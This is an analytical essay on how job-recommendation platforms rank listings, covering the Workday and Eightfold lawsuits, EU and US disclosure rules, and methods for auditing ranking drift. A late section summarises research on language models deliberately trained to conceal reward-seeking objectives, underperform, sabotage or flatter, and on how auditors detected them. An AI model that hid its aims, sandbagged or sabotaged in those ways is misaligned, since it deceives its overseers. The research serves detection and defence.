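Suppose two care assistants use the same service. A clinic has one vacancy and a 50% chance of filling it if anyone applies. If both apply, it is equally likely to choose either. A second employer has a 40% chance of hiring either one who applies. If the service sends both to the clinic, each has a 25% chance of a job. If it sends one to each employer, their chances are 50% and 40%, so both are better off, but each would rather be the one sent to the clinic.

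The French team behind La Bonne Boîte's emails faced the same choice and sent some people to their second-best firm. A strict duty to each worker might forbid that. The service could draw lots for the clinic or favour whoever has been out of work longest. Either rule would have to come from a theory of fairness between workers, because loyalty to both workers doesn't settle which of them to send there.

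## What the law says about whom a hiring platform acts for and what it must disclose

A duty of loyalty to workers is still only a proposal. Existing laws are narrower. Some forbid hiring software to discriminate against protected groups, and others, mostly from the European Union, make certain platforms explain how they rank what they show. The leading American lawsuit over such discrimination is against Workday, whose software employers use to collect and sort applications.

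### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and had been rejected every time. Once he applied at 12:55 a.m. and the rejection arrived within the hour. He argues that the software has a disparate impact, meaning that it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group.

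American discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024, and he rewrote it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, then argued in his support that Workday could be liable as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of employers, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024).

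In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the argument that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Mobley argued that employers had delegated to Workday the traditional task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward, and that this made Workday liable. In her ruling of 12 July 2024, Lin contrasted Workday's role with that of a spreadsheet maker. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and reject everyone over forty, the maker isn't liable, because its program takes no part in the decision.

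She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if vendors couldn't be liable as agents, nobody would be liable for the discrimination.

Judge Lin let Mobley's disparate-impact claims go ahead on the facts he alleged but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. The ruling did not find that Workday's software discriminates.

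### What an employer's agent owes an applicant

As the employers' agent, Workday would owe applicants only what an employer owes them under these statutes, which is a duty not to discriminate. Otherwise, an employer and its agent may choose whoever suits the employer best. If the nursing home's software rejects the care assistant because she won't work nights, that is generally lawful unless the rule unjustifiably excludes a protected group, such as people whose disability prevents night work. The software's maker has no duty to tell her that the clinic is hiring, and any loyalty it owes is to the nursing home.

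Lin looked at what employers had delegated, not at what the vendor called itself. Indeed states in its terms that it is nobody's agent, but by Lin's reasoning this might not protect it if employers let it reject applicants for them.

The part of the ruling that Mobley lost may matter more for job recommenders. The main federal law on race and sex discrimination defines an employment agency as anyone who regularly undertakes to find employees for an employer, or to find employees opportunities to work. Lin held that Workday did not meet this definition, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself and nobody alleged that Workday brought listings to job seekers' attention, as LinkedIn and Indeed do. She also cited a 1970 decision that limits the definition to companies for which finding workers or jobs is a significant part of their business, a test that job boards seem to meet.

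Even so, the statute bars agencies from refusing to refer people on grounds such as race or sex, so a site that put the night job first for everyone would comply. Lin also left open whether applicants can bring disparate-impact claims against employment agencies.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim, which allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join. She found that the applicants had plausibly faced a common policy, the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she extended the collective to people screened by HiredScore, a product line Workday had bought, and that in December she approved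 a plan for notifying applicants. They had until 7 March 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did.

Workday argued that the federal age law gives job applicants no right to sue over disparate impact, a view two federal appeals courts have taken, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin let the claim continue in March 2026 and later refused Workday an early appeal on the point, as Mealey's reported in July in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). Workday can raise the argument again after a final judgment, so the age claim could still fail for a reason unrelated to AI.

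On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, including those of applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly ran its tools from its headquarters in the state. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in work history as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday calls the allegations false and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

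A less noticed ruling on 29 May shows how hard it is for plaintiffs to get evidence. They had asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests, but a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also declined to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant records. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to put lawyers in charge of such testing to help keep the results privileged. LinkedIn would find it harder to claim privilege for its tests of the seeker weight, because they were ordinary product experiments and it published some of the results.

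In September the plaintiffs sought to bring a class action, which would cover applicants without requiring them to sign up. On 10 November Workday opposed it and asked Lin to break up the age collective. In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of those who joined, "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

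That comparison would seriously weaken the plaintiffs' case if the two sets of employers were otherwise alike, but they may have had different jobs and applicants. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages, but this is little evidence of whether the software discriminates. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued.

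### Credit-reporting law and the Eightfold suit

The plaintiffs in a second American lawsuit do not need to prove bias. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, whose software ranks job candidates for companies including Microsoft and Chevron. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they allege that Eightfold gathers data from online sources such as social media and uses it to rate people who never see the result.

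The plaintiffs suing Eightfold rely mainly on the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets people see and dispute reports that a company compiles about them for lenders, landlords or employers. An employer must give an applicant a copy before rejecting her because of such a report. The plaintiffs want the court to treat Eightfold's "Match Score" as one of these reports. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) describes this approach as more direct than earlier challenges to hiring software. Damages run from $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, according to the National Law Review, so a class of one million people could claim between $100 million and $1 billion.

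Eightfold replies that it sells software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company denies compiling dossiers from outside sources. The case has moved to federal court, where briefing on Eightfold's motion to dismiss ended in July. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion, and *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the suit as active in October.

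If the plaintiffs win, the care assistant could find out that the nursing home's software had marked her down for a job she never held, and have the mistake corrected. She would still learn nothing about the order of jobs on her own page, because the act covers reports that a company supplies to somebody else, while a job recommender's scores help decide what she sees herself. The lists of suggested candidates that a platform sends to recruiters are closer to those reports.

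### Which European rules apply to which platform

Several EU rules require some explanation of a ranking, but each defines the platforms it covers differently. The table shows how they apply to three companies. "Probably" marks an answer based on the wording of the law, not on a court decision.

| Rule | LinkedIn's job pages | Indeed | Uber's offers to drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 (main ranking parameters) | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
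| Digital Services Act, Article 40 (access for researchers) | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Probably, for targeted job ads | Probably, for targeted job ads | Probably |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 (paid ranking) | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Platform Work Directive | No | No | Yes |

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, though small companies are exempt. A platform that recommends content must state in its terms the main criteria it uses to choose recommendations, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change them. The act defines a platform as a service that stores and publishes information at a user's request. That definition fits a site where employers post vacancies, but it may not fit HiringCafe, which collects vacancies from employers' websites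 itself.

Article 27 doesn't require platforms to disclose numerical weights. LinkedIn could comply by stating that it considers relevance, expected engagement and whether the employer has paid. In the worked example of its auction, raising the seeker weight moved the clinic's day job above the nursing home's night job, but that statement would be accurate both before and after the change. LinkedIn might not have to revise it if it later lowered the weight. Indeed's terms already list its main factors in this way, and workers still can't tell how much each one counts.

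The Platform-to-Business Regulation, in force since 2020, seems not to cover most job boards. Article 5 requires platforms to describe how payment can influence ranking and what effect it has, but the regulation protects businesses that use a platform to offer goods or services to consumers, and an employer with a vacancy offers neither. Uber is probably outside both this regulation and the Digital Services Act for a different reason. Both laws deal with online intermediaries, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that Uber's ride service was a transport service. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, arguing that newer laws cover much of the same ground, but those laws don't fully replace it for paid job rankings.

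### The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

The AI Act classifies AI used for recruitment as high-risk, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements", to filter applications and to evaluate candidates. A paid listing that LinkedIn targets at particular members fits that description well. The category less clearly covers free listings that the site suggests to a worker, because the platform might say it is helping her search rather than recruiting her. The act exempts some low-risk tools, but never those that profile people, as most job recommenders do.

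The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so a platform has some reason to launch a new ranker early. But platforms constantly retrain and adjust their models, so regulators will have to decide which changes are significant.

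Once the duties apply, providers must check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm fundamental rights. They must also write technical documentation, including "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of the different parameters. Full documentation of LinkedIn's auction would have to describe the seeker weight. Providers must give the documentation to the authorities on request, but workers have no general right to read it. A person can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects her, but it's doubtful that leaving one vacancy off a page counts as a decision about her.

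Workers would learn more under the Platform Work Directive. It covers companies that organise paid work through automated systems, such as Uber, but not sites that only advertise offers or list service providers. Platforms must tell workers the main parameters behind automated decisions on pay and access to work, the relative importance of those parameters, and how the worker's own behaviour affects the decisions. Uber's drivers could then find out whether turning down one offer affects the next, which they could not do through their data requests.

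EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It generally binds companies only through those national laws, so drivers in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for its protections. It does not apply in the United Kingdom. It also does not expressly require Uber to show drivers what each passenger paid.

### Is a job seeker a consumer?

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders outright from showing consumers online search results without clearly disclosing any payment made to rank a product higher. This would be a powerful rule for job boards, but a job seeker may not count as a "consumer", and a job listing may not count as a "product".

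A consumer is somebody acting for purposes outside her trade, business, craft or profession, and looking for work is hard to separate from a profession. In *Benincasa* (1997) the Court of Justice held that a man who had signed a franchise contract to open a shop was not a consumer, even though he hadn't started trading. But he was going into business for himself, while the care assistant wants to be an employee. Germany's definition of a consumer excludes people acting in a commercial or self-employed capacity, and its Federal Labour Court has treated employees as consumers in disputes over their employment contracts.

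Calling a vacancy a product is also odd, because the employer is buying the worker's labour, not selling her anything. A stronger argument is that the product is the job board's own search service, which she uses for free. Calling the results "best matches" when payment decided their order might then mislead her about that service. This argument would rely on the directive's general rules about misleading practices instead of the specific ban, and a court would have to find that the hidden payment affected what she did.

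American regulators have worried less about the definition. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Care.com, a site for finding care work, for $8.5 million over allegations that it had exaggerated how many jobs were available and what they paid. In 2020 the agency settled a case against LendEDU, a loan-comparison site that had sold places in rankings it described as unbiased. These cases suggest that the FTC could act against a job board that sold places in a list it presented as neutral.

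In the EU, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act applies regardless of whom a platform acts for, because it protects everyone who uses the platform. When a company pays to promote something, the platform must label it as an advertisement and name the company that paid. On a plain reading, this includes promoted jobs. Indeed's statement that all job ads are advertising doesn't obviously satisfy the rule, because a worker needs to know which employers paid for prominence.

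With labels, the care assistant could see that the nursing home had paid for first place, but she still couldn't see that the clinic's free listing would otherwise have ranked first. Once a platform has disclosed the payment, it is also hard to call the ranking deceptive, however badly it serves her.

### Audits that compare groups

New York City requires testing as well as disclosure. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers and employment agencies to commission a yearly independent bias audit of the automated tools they use to screen candidates. They must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

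The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. It doesn't cover age or disability, two of the main grounds in the Workday case. According to the city's guidance, the law also doesn't apply to tools that search CV databases or invite people to apply. Under the law, someone becomes a candidate only when she applies for a particular job, and a job recommender is used before that point.

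In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The responsible department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The number of complaints is a poor guide to how many employers comply, since applicants seldom know that a tool has screened them. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools did not reach the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

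This kind of audit would not detect drift even with better enforcement. Its main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose the city applied it to a job board that shows the clinic's day job to 40% of male care assistants and 36% of female ones. The ratio is 36/40, or 0.9. The nursing home then pays for promotion, and its night job replaces the clinic's on half of all the pages. Now 20% of the men and 18% of the women see the day job. Half the people who would have seen the better job no longer do, but the ratio is still 0.9.

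Newer American laws also focus on discrimination. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, Mills reports. Colorado's AI law targeted unequal treatment of protected groups and unequal effects on them. A federal judge suspended its enforcement in April 2026 after the AI company xAI challenged it, according to Epstein Becker Green.

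This emphasis makes sense because discrimination is a serious wrong, and an auditor can compare groups without first deciding which job is best for each person. A law against drift would need a different benchmark, and legislators have not agreed on one.

### The rule that comes closest

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act offers the best existing chance of exposing a ranking that served employers at every worker's expense. It lets approved researchers obtain internal data from very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). The Commission has listed LinkedIn as a very large platform since 2023, but it has not listed Indeed. Researchers have been able to apply under the detailed rules since 29 October 2025. Under those rules they may request, for example, data about recommendations and the results of product tests.

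A research team could therefore ask for LinkedIn's bids, relevance scores and seeker weights, or for the full results of the experiment in which LinkedIn lowered the seeker weight for some members. The application would go to the regulator in Ireland, where LinkedIn has its European base. LinkedIn could object that the data would reveal trade secrets, and the regulator would then decide whether to narrow the request.

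The researchers would also have to show that their work concerned a "systemic risk", such as harm to fundamental rights. The act's examples include discrimination and consumer protection, so a study of bias would again be easier to justify than a study of drift. But the list isn't exhaustive. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right of access to a free placement service, and a researcher could argue that a service isn't really free if employers' payments determine what the worker finds. Nobody appears to have tried this argument, and a regulator might answer that the right concerns public employment services.

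The Commission and the Irish regulator can directly order LinkedIn to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender, which would include how it balances bids against relevance. But the act sets no minimum weight that a platform must give its users' interests. If LinkedIn disclosed that it gave job seekers' interests almost no weight, the regulator would still have to show that this created a systemic risk before it could make the company give them more.

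## Methods for detecting a shift away from the worker's interests

European law may give researchers access to LinkedIn's records, but it doesn't specify how to measure drift. Several methods are available, and they differ mainly in the access they require. In the table, the auditor can be a researcher, a regulator or the platform.

| Method | What the auditor can see | Access needed | What it would miss | How a platform could game it |
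|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious profiles | Lists shown to invented workers | Accounts on the site | Bids, scores and effects on real people | Detect the accounts and show them better lists |
| Donated browsing data | Pages that volunteers saw | Volunteers' consent | Jobs left off the page | Change the page's code so that recording tools fail |
| Pooled data requests | Years of records about each person | A legal right and many requesters | Jobs never shown, other employers' bids | Reply late, in files that are hard to match |
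| Counterfactual re-ranking | The list without the commercial terms | Scores, bids and ranking code | Past payments' effects on the training data | Move the commercial preference into the relevance score |
| Randomised trial of commercial terms | Their effect on what workers see and do | Control of the live ranking | Slow or rare effects | Stop early and measure only clicks |
| Long-term follow-up | Pay and time in the job | Employment or tax records | The cause, without random groups | Follow only the workers who found jobs |
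| Check against stated preferences | How many jobs fit what workers asked for | Workers' answers and their lists | Wishes nobody asked about | Stop asking about awkward preferences |
| Log of changes to objective weights | When the ranking's aims changed | Internal records | Feedback loops, which need no change | Change the training data instead |

### Auditing from outside

The Chinese job-board audit used profiles that followed a fixed routine. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead let AI agents decide which posts to like, which authors to follow and what to ignore on the social network X. They ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days after the 2024 US election. Each agent had one of 14 personas built from census and survey data, with 80 accounts per persona. The researchers randomly varied the age, gender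 or location that X could see. Since accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, a consistent difference between their feeds had to come from X's response to the changed detail.

On a job board, an agent could play the care assistant, with instructions to seek day shifts and ignore night work. The auditor could then measure how quickly night jobs disappear from her list. If free listings for night jobs disappear within a week but equally suitable paid listings remain after a month, payment is the most likely reason.

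Morosini and colleagues point out that outsiders can't rerun the same moment with one input changed. Outsiders see only the lists their accounts received, so they can often show that a ranking has changed but not why. Averages can also mislead them. On X, the average effects of age, gender and location were mostly near zero, but individual personas had about twice as many significant effects as expected by chance, in different directions. A job board's average could likewise stay level while nurses' lists improved and care assistants' lists got worse.

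Fake accounts raise ethical problems too. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that researchers often hide that their accounts are fake, because the results would otherwise be less realistic. If real people deal with those accounts, an ethics board should ideally review the study and the researchers should tell those people afterwards. On a job board, a recruiter may spend time on an applicant who doesn't exist. An auditor can avoid this by browsing without applying, but then the recommender has less behaviour to base its recommendations on.

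Donated data come from real job seekers, for example through a browser extension that saves each page as they see it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, warn that if researchers collect donated data later, the original content may be gone. A browsing history donated in June might include a link to the clinic's job but no record of its hours or pay, because the advert has been taken down.

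A browser extension can also change the page that volunteers see. It could move paid listings to the bottom for a random half of the volunteers, and the auditor could compare what the two halves apply for. This randomised trial wouldn't need the platform's permission, but the extension could only reorder jobs that the site had already sent.

Job seekers could pool data requests, as Uber's drivers did. The replies might include the jobs each person saw and clicked on over several years, which would help with a before-and-after comparison. They probably wouldn't include vacancies the site didn't show that person, since those aren't obviously data about the person who made the request.

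Platforms also offer official research tools, but these can be incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer used two fake accounts to collect more than 4,000 posts from Instagram and TikTok, then looked for the same posts in the companies' tools. The tools lacked up to about half the content and up to 83% of the accompanying data. For one Instagram post, the user's browser received 236 data fields, while the research tool offered 100. Both companies have since changed what they provide, and the tools cover public posts, whereas a study of drift needs internal records. Still, an auditor who receives official data from a job board should save some pages independently and check that they match the official data.

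### How many profiles an audit needs

Suppose an auditor suspects that paid listings have risen from 30% to 35% of the slots on a job board. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (the power). The number of slots to check in each group, before and after the suspected change, is

*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

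Here *p* is the average of the two shares, 0.325, and *d* is the difference between them, 0.05. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen error rates. This gives about 1,380 slots per group.

Slots on the same list tend to be alike, because employers in some occupations advertise much more than in others. The auditor therefore needs more than the 138 profiles per group that would be enough if the ten slots on each list were independent. If the correlation between slots is 0.1, the auditor needs 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many profiles, or about 260 per group. At a correlation of 0.3, the auditor needs about 510 per group.

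Small changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 30% to 31% would take about 6,300 profiles per group, even at the lower correlation. Zhang and Kuhn's audit in China had 1,120 profiles of each gender, and two groups of that size could detect a rise of about 2.4 percentage points. Following the same profiles before and after the change would help, because lasting differences between profiles would cancel out.

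Adding profiles reduces only random variation. If Indeed's limits on free listings lead more employers to pay, the share of paid slots will rise on everybody's page without any change to the ranking formula. The auditor also has to check whether the extra paid jobs are worse than the ones they replaced.

### Re-running the ranking without the commercial terms

Counterfactual re-ranking is a more direct way to detect a shift away from the worker's interests. The auditor samples past page views and obtains the full list of candidate jobs for each, with their bids, predicted click chances and relevance scores. The auditor first reproduces the list the worker saw, to test whether the records are complete, then removes the commercial terms from the ranking formula, ranks the same jobs again and compares the two lists.

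In the earlier auction example, with a seeker weight of 0.10, the nursing home's night job beat the clinic's day job by 0.33 to 0.24. Removing the bids leaves only weighted relevance, and the clinic leads by 0.08 to 0.03. The auditor can instead keep the click predictions and give every job the same bid. At $2 each, the clinic leads by 0.24 to 0.13. Both methods rank the clinic first here, but they would rank a job differently if it had a catchy title that people click on and then don't want the job, so the auditor should report which method was used.

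The auditor also has to remove commercial terms from the earlier stages, where LinkedIn selects paid and free jobs by different rules. A re-run can't restore free listings that Indeed has already dropped, so the auditor would need an archive of expired listings and a way to check which vacancies were still open.

Even a complete re-run leaves out the effect of past payments on the training data. In the earlier model of a feedback loop, a paid boost of 3 brought night jobs to 88% of the care assistant's list by the sixth round. Removing the boost from that round alone would lower their share to 72%, but the share would have been 3% if nobody had ever paid. An auditor using the re-run would detect only 16 points of the 85-point effect. The auditor could detect more by retraining the relevance model before the re-run, using clicks from pages where the site had put the jobs in random order.

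A platform could also hide a commercial preference inside the relevance score. For example, it might add a measure of "listing quality" that is higher for employers who pay. Removing the bids would leave this advantage in place. An auditor can check for it by entering the same vacancy twice, changing only the payment fields, and seeing whether the relevance score changes.

Proxies for payment are harder to find, but the auditor can compare paid and free job listings with the same relevance score. If workers who see both kinds in similar positions consistently rate the free listings higher, the score overstates the relevance of the paid ones.

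Re-ranking the posted jobs without counting payment measures how much payment changes their order. The resulting list isn't quite what a non-commercial site would show, because some employers would stop posting if they couldn't buy prominence.

### Trials, follow-up and records of changes

To learn how payment affects job seekers as well as the lists they see, the platform has to change the commercial terms for some of them. Pourbabaee and colleagues did this when they raised and lowered the seeker weight, but reported only the effect on relevance. A fuller trial would reduce or remove the commercial terms for a random group for several months, then compare that group's applications, hires and pay with those of other job seekers.

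The group shown less commercial pages would need its own ranking model, trained only on that group's behaviour. Otherwise the model would keep learning from how everybody else responds to more commercial pages. Employers may also spend the money not used on this group on everybody else, which would make the other pages more commercial than usual and exaggerate the difference. Assigning whole towns to each version would reduce this spillover, but a precise estimate would then require more people.

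*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* estimates that, because hires are so rare, detecting welfare differences from hiring rates alone would take a sample several orders of magnitude larger than those in its own trials. By the formula used earlier, detecting a 0.4 percentage point effect on employment, the size of the Swedish recommendations' effect, takes about 234,000 people per group. LinkedIn has enough members for such a trial, but no university could recruit that many volunteers.

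Following people for six months or a year would show whether they kept their jobs and what they earned. The platform's own records aren't enough, because they miss people who find work elsewhere. The French researchers had this problem with the public employment service's data, so they added official records of new hires where they could link them to a vacancy. The auditor should include people who never found a job, since leaving them out could make a bad ranking look good. Job retention is also ambiguous. The care assistant may stay in the night job because she likes it or because her page never shows her a day job.

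An auditor could use an internal log to decide which periods to examine. The log should record more than a single seeker weight, because Pourbabaee's long-run method can set a different one for each person in each period. The auditor would need the rule that sets the weights, their distribution across occupations, and every change to the training targets, the blending model and the minimum level of engagement. If the platform introduced a change in one region first, the auditor could also use the log to find a comparison group, which the researchers studying Uber's drivers lacked. Sending each entry to a regulator when it is made would stop the platform from changing the record later.

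Some sites already describe commercial influence in general terms. Burke and colleagues quote a help page where Spotify acknowledges that "commercial considerations" may influence its recommendations in some cases, and they call such openness rare. Spotify's statement doesn't give the size of the influence, so it would still be accurate if the influence doubled.

Comparing recommended jobs with workers' stated preferences is the cheapest method for a platform to run every day. If the care assistant asks for day shifts and her top ten goes from eight day jobs to four, while local vacancies stay much the same, the change needs an explanation. A change in how closely the list matches her preferences is more informative than the closeness of the match itself, because in the French trials the recommender that best matched what workers asked for also got their lowest ratings.

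### The welfare gap

An auditor who wants a single figure could report the welfare gap:

welfare gap = score of the best available list − score of the list shown.

Each list's score is the sum of its jobs' welfare scores. The French researchers derived each job's welfare score from the chance that a worker applies and the chance that she is then hired. They used the gap to compare several recommenders at a single point in time, but an auditor could calculate it every month for one recommender. Because the supply of vacancies changes, it helps to express the gap as a percentage of the best list's score.

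In this example, the page has room for two of the same three vacancies as before. In January the site shows the care assistant the clinic and the hospital. In June it shows her the nursing home and the clinic. By the welfare scores calculated earlier, the January page is the best possible, so its gap is zero. The June page scores 0.0142 out of a possible 0.0183, a gap of 22%.

Suppose the auditor doesn't trust application data and prefers to score jobs by pay and hiring chance. The hospital pays €2,300 a month, and the care assistant has a 2% chance of being hired there. The nursing home and the clinic each pay €2,000, with hiring chances of 6% and 5%. The care assistant would accept €1,800, and the "extra pay" in the table is the amount above that.

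| How the auditor scores a job | Hospital | Nursing home | Clinic | Gap in January | Gap in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare score | 0.0071 | 0.0031 | 0.0112 | 0% | 22% |
| Extra pay only | 500 | 200 | 200 | 0% | 43% |
| Extra pay × hiring chance | 10 | 12 | 10 | 9% | 0% |
| Extra pay × hiring chance squared | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 43% | 0% |

The page got worse under two of the rules and better under two. The last rule might suit someone who urgently needs any job, and the second might suit someone who already has a job and can wait. None of the pay rules accounts for her wish to work days. An auditor should therefore choose the rules before seeing the results and report results for more than one.

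An auditor can sometimes tell that a change is bad for a worker without choosing how to weight pay, distance, hours and the chance of being hired. If a sponsored job replaces an unsponsored one that pays more, is closer to the worker's home, has the hours she asked for and is at least as likely to hire her, the change is bad for her under any sensible weighting. Counting only such replacements would miss many less clear cases, but a platform would find it hard to dispute the ones counted.

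The order of the list also matters because fewer people look at the second place. If that place counts for half as much as the first, the June page has a gap of 41% by the welfare score with the nursing home first and 14% with the clinic first. A simple sum gives 22% in either order, so it would not show that a platform had moved paid jobs up the page without adding any.

The auditor also has to keep the scoring model fixed. After months of night jobs, the care assistant's chance of applying for one might rise from 5% to 20%. If the auditor retrains the model on her new behaviour, the nursing home's welfare score rises to 0.0134, the June page becomes the best possible and the gap falls to zero, even though the ranking hasn't improved. But her wishes may have changed, so the auditor could report the gap under both the old and new models and ask her about the difference.

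"Best available" should include vacancies not listed on the platform. Otherwise a platform could reduce its gap by removing good free listings. A large index of employers' career pages, such as HiringCafe's, could supply the missing jobs. The auditor should also estimate hiring chances independently, because a platform that supplied its own estimates could make free jobs look harder to get.

Even a faultless ranking would probably have some gap. The best list contains the jobs with the highest estimated scores, and some of those estimates are too high by chance. A platform may also spread applicants across vacancies so they don't all compete for the same one. Both are reasons to give more weight to a rise in the gap than to its level, and to look at the workers with the largest gaps as well as the average.

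### What audits of language models can teach

Drift can also come from something a model learned that nobody wrote down. AI researchers have studied a similar problem in language models by deliberately training a fault into a model and testing whether auditors can find it.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a language model to seek high scores from the system that graded its answers, then to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. In a later game, auditors who could only give models inputs and read the outputs failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

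In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator played the 2025 game in place of the human teams. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many investigators working in parallel. The most useful tools were training-data search and interpretability, which looks for meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity. Both need access that a platform rarely gives outsiders. The researchers had developed the investigator on the same game, so its success rate elsewhere could be lower.

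AuditBench found that tools with more access to a model were not always better at detecting hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than this one. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the behaviour, averaging 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest. The benchmark didn't test searches of the training data, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding about them.

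Two other experiments are closer to what an auditor of job rankings would face. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested five versions of Anthropic's Claude, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. A person using an automated auditor classified all five correctly. The auditor's summaries and average scores alone were enough to identify only one saboteur. The auditor had flagged clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence was lost among thousands of results. The person found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The test was fairly easy because the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing.

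Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, gave a small language model a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta, which an automated auditor found in 33% of sessions. They then trained a small add-on to make the original, unbiased model imitate the suspect one. The add-on was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly copied the strongest and most consistent one. This made the preference for Fanta obvious, and the auditor found it in every session. For a preference for owls, detection rose from 37% to 70%. Larger add-ons worked much less well, and the researchers think the method succeeded partly because the add-on resembled the way they had planted the bias.

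Comparing a suspect model with an earlier one also works well for job recommenders, and it is easier there because a ranker outputs numerical scores. An auditor can run the old and new versions on the same workers and jobs and subtract one set of scores from the other. It helps to have the scores as well as the order. If the new version adds 0.02 to the score of every sponsored job, the order may not change on most of the sampled pages, but the scores of sponsored jobs will always differ by 0.02.

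A regulator could also run the same game on a ranker by having someone add a known tilt to a copy of it, such as a 10% lift for night jobs, and seeing which auditors find it. This would show how large a tilt each method can detect, which nobody can learn from a real system because its true tilt is unknown. Reading the worst cases individually would work just as well for job lists as for conversations.

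Tools that rely on conversation wouldn't work, because a ranker can't answer questions or reveal anything in conversation. The planted behaviours are also secret and fairly distinct, whereas LinkedIn's engineers know about the bid term and have published it. Outsiders still don't know how much it harms workers. Drift might also come from many small decisions about training data and page layout, with no single objective to find.

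In one of the AuditBench behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. A job board that recognised an auditor's fictitious profiles could similarly show them unusually good job lists. The auditor could check for this by comparing those lists with pages donated by similar real workers.

### Can anyone observe a worker's true interests?

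A platform could object that all these methods depend on knowing which job would be best for the worker, which nobody can observe. The care assistant may not know this herself, and an auditor knows less about her than she does. The worked example supports this objection, since reasonable ways of weighing pay against the chance of being hired gave different answers about whether her page had got better or worse.

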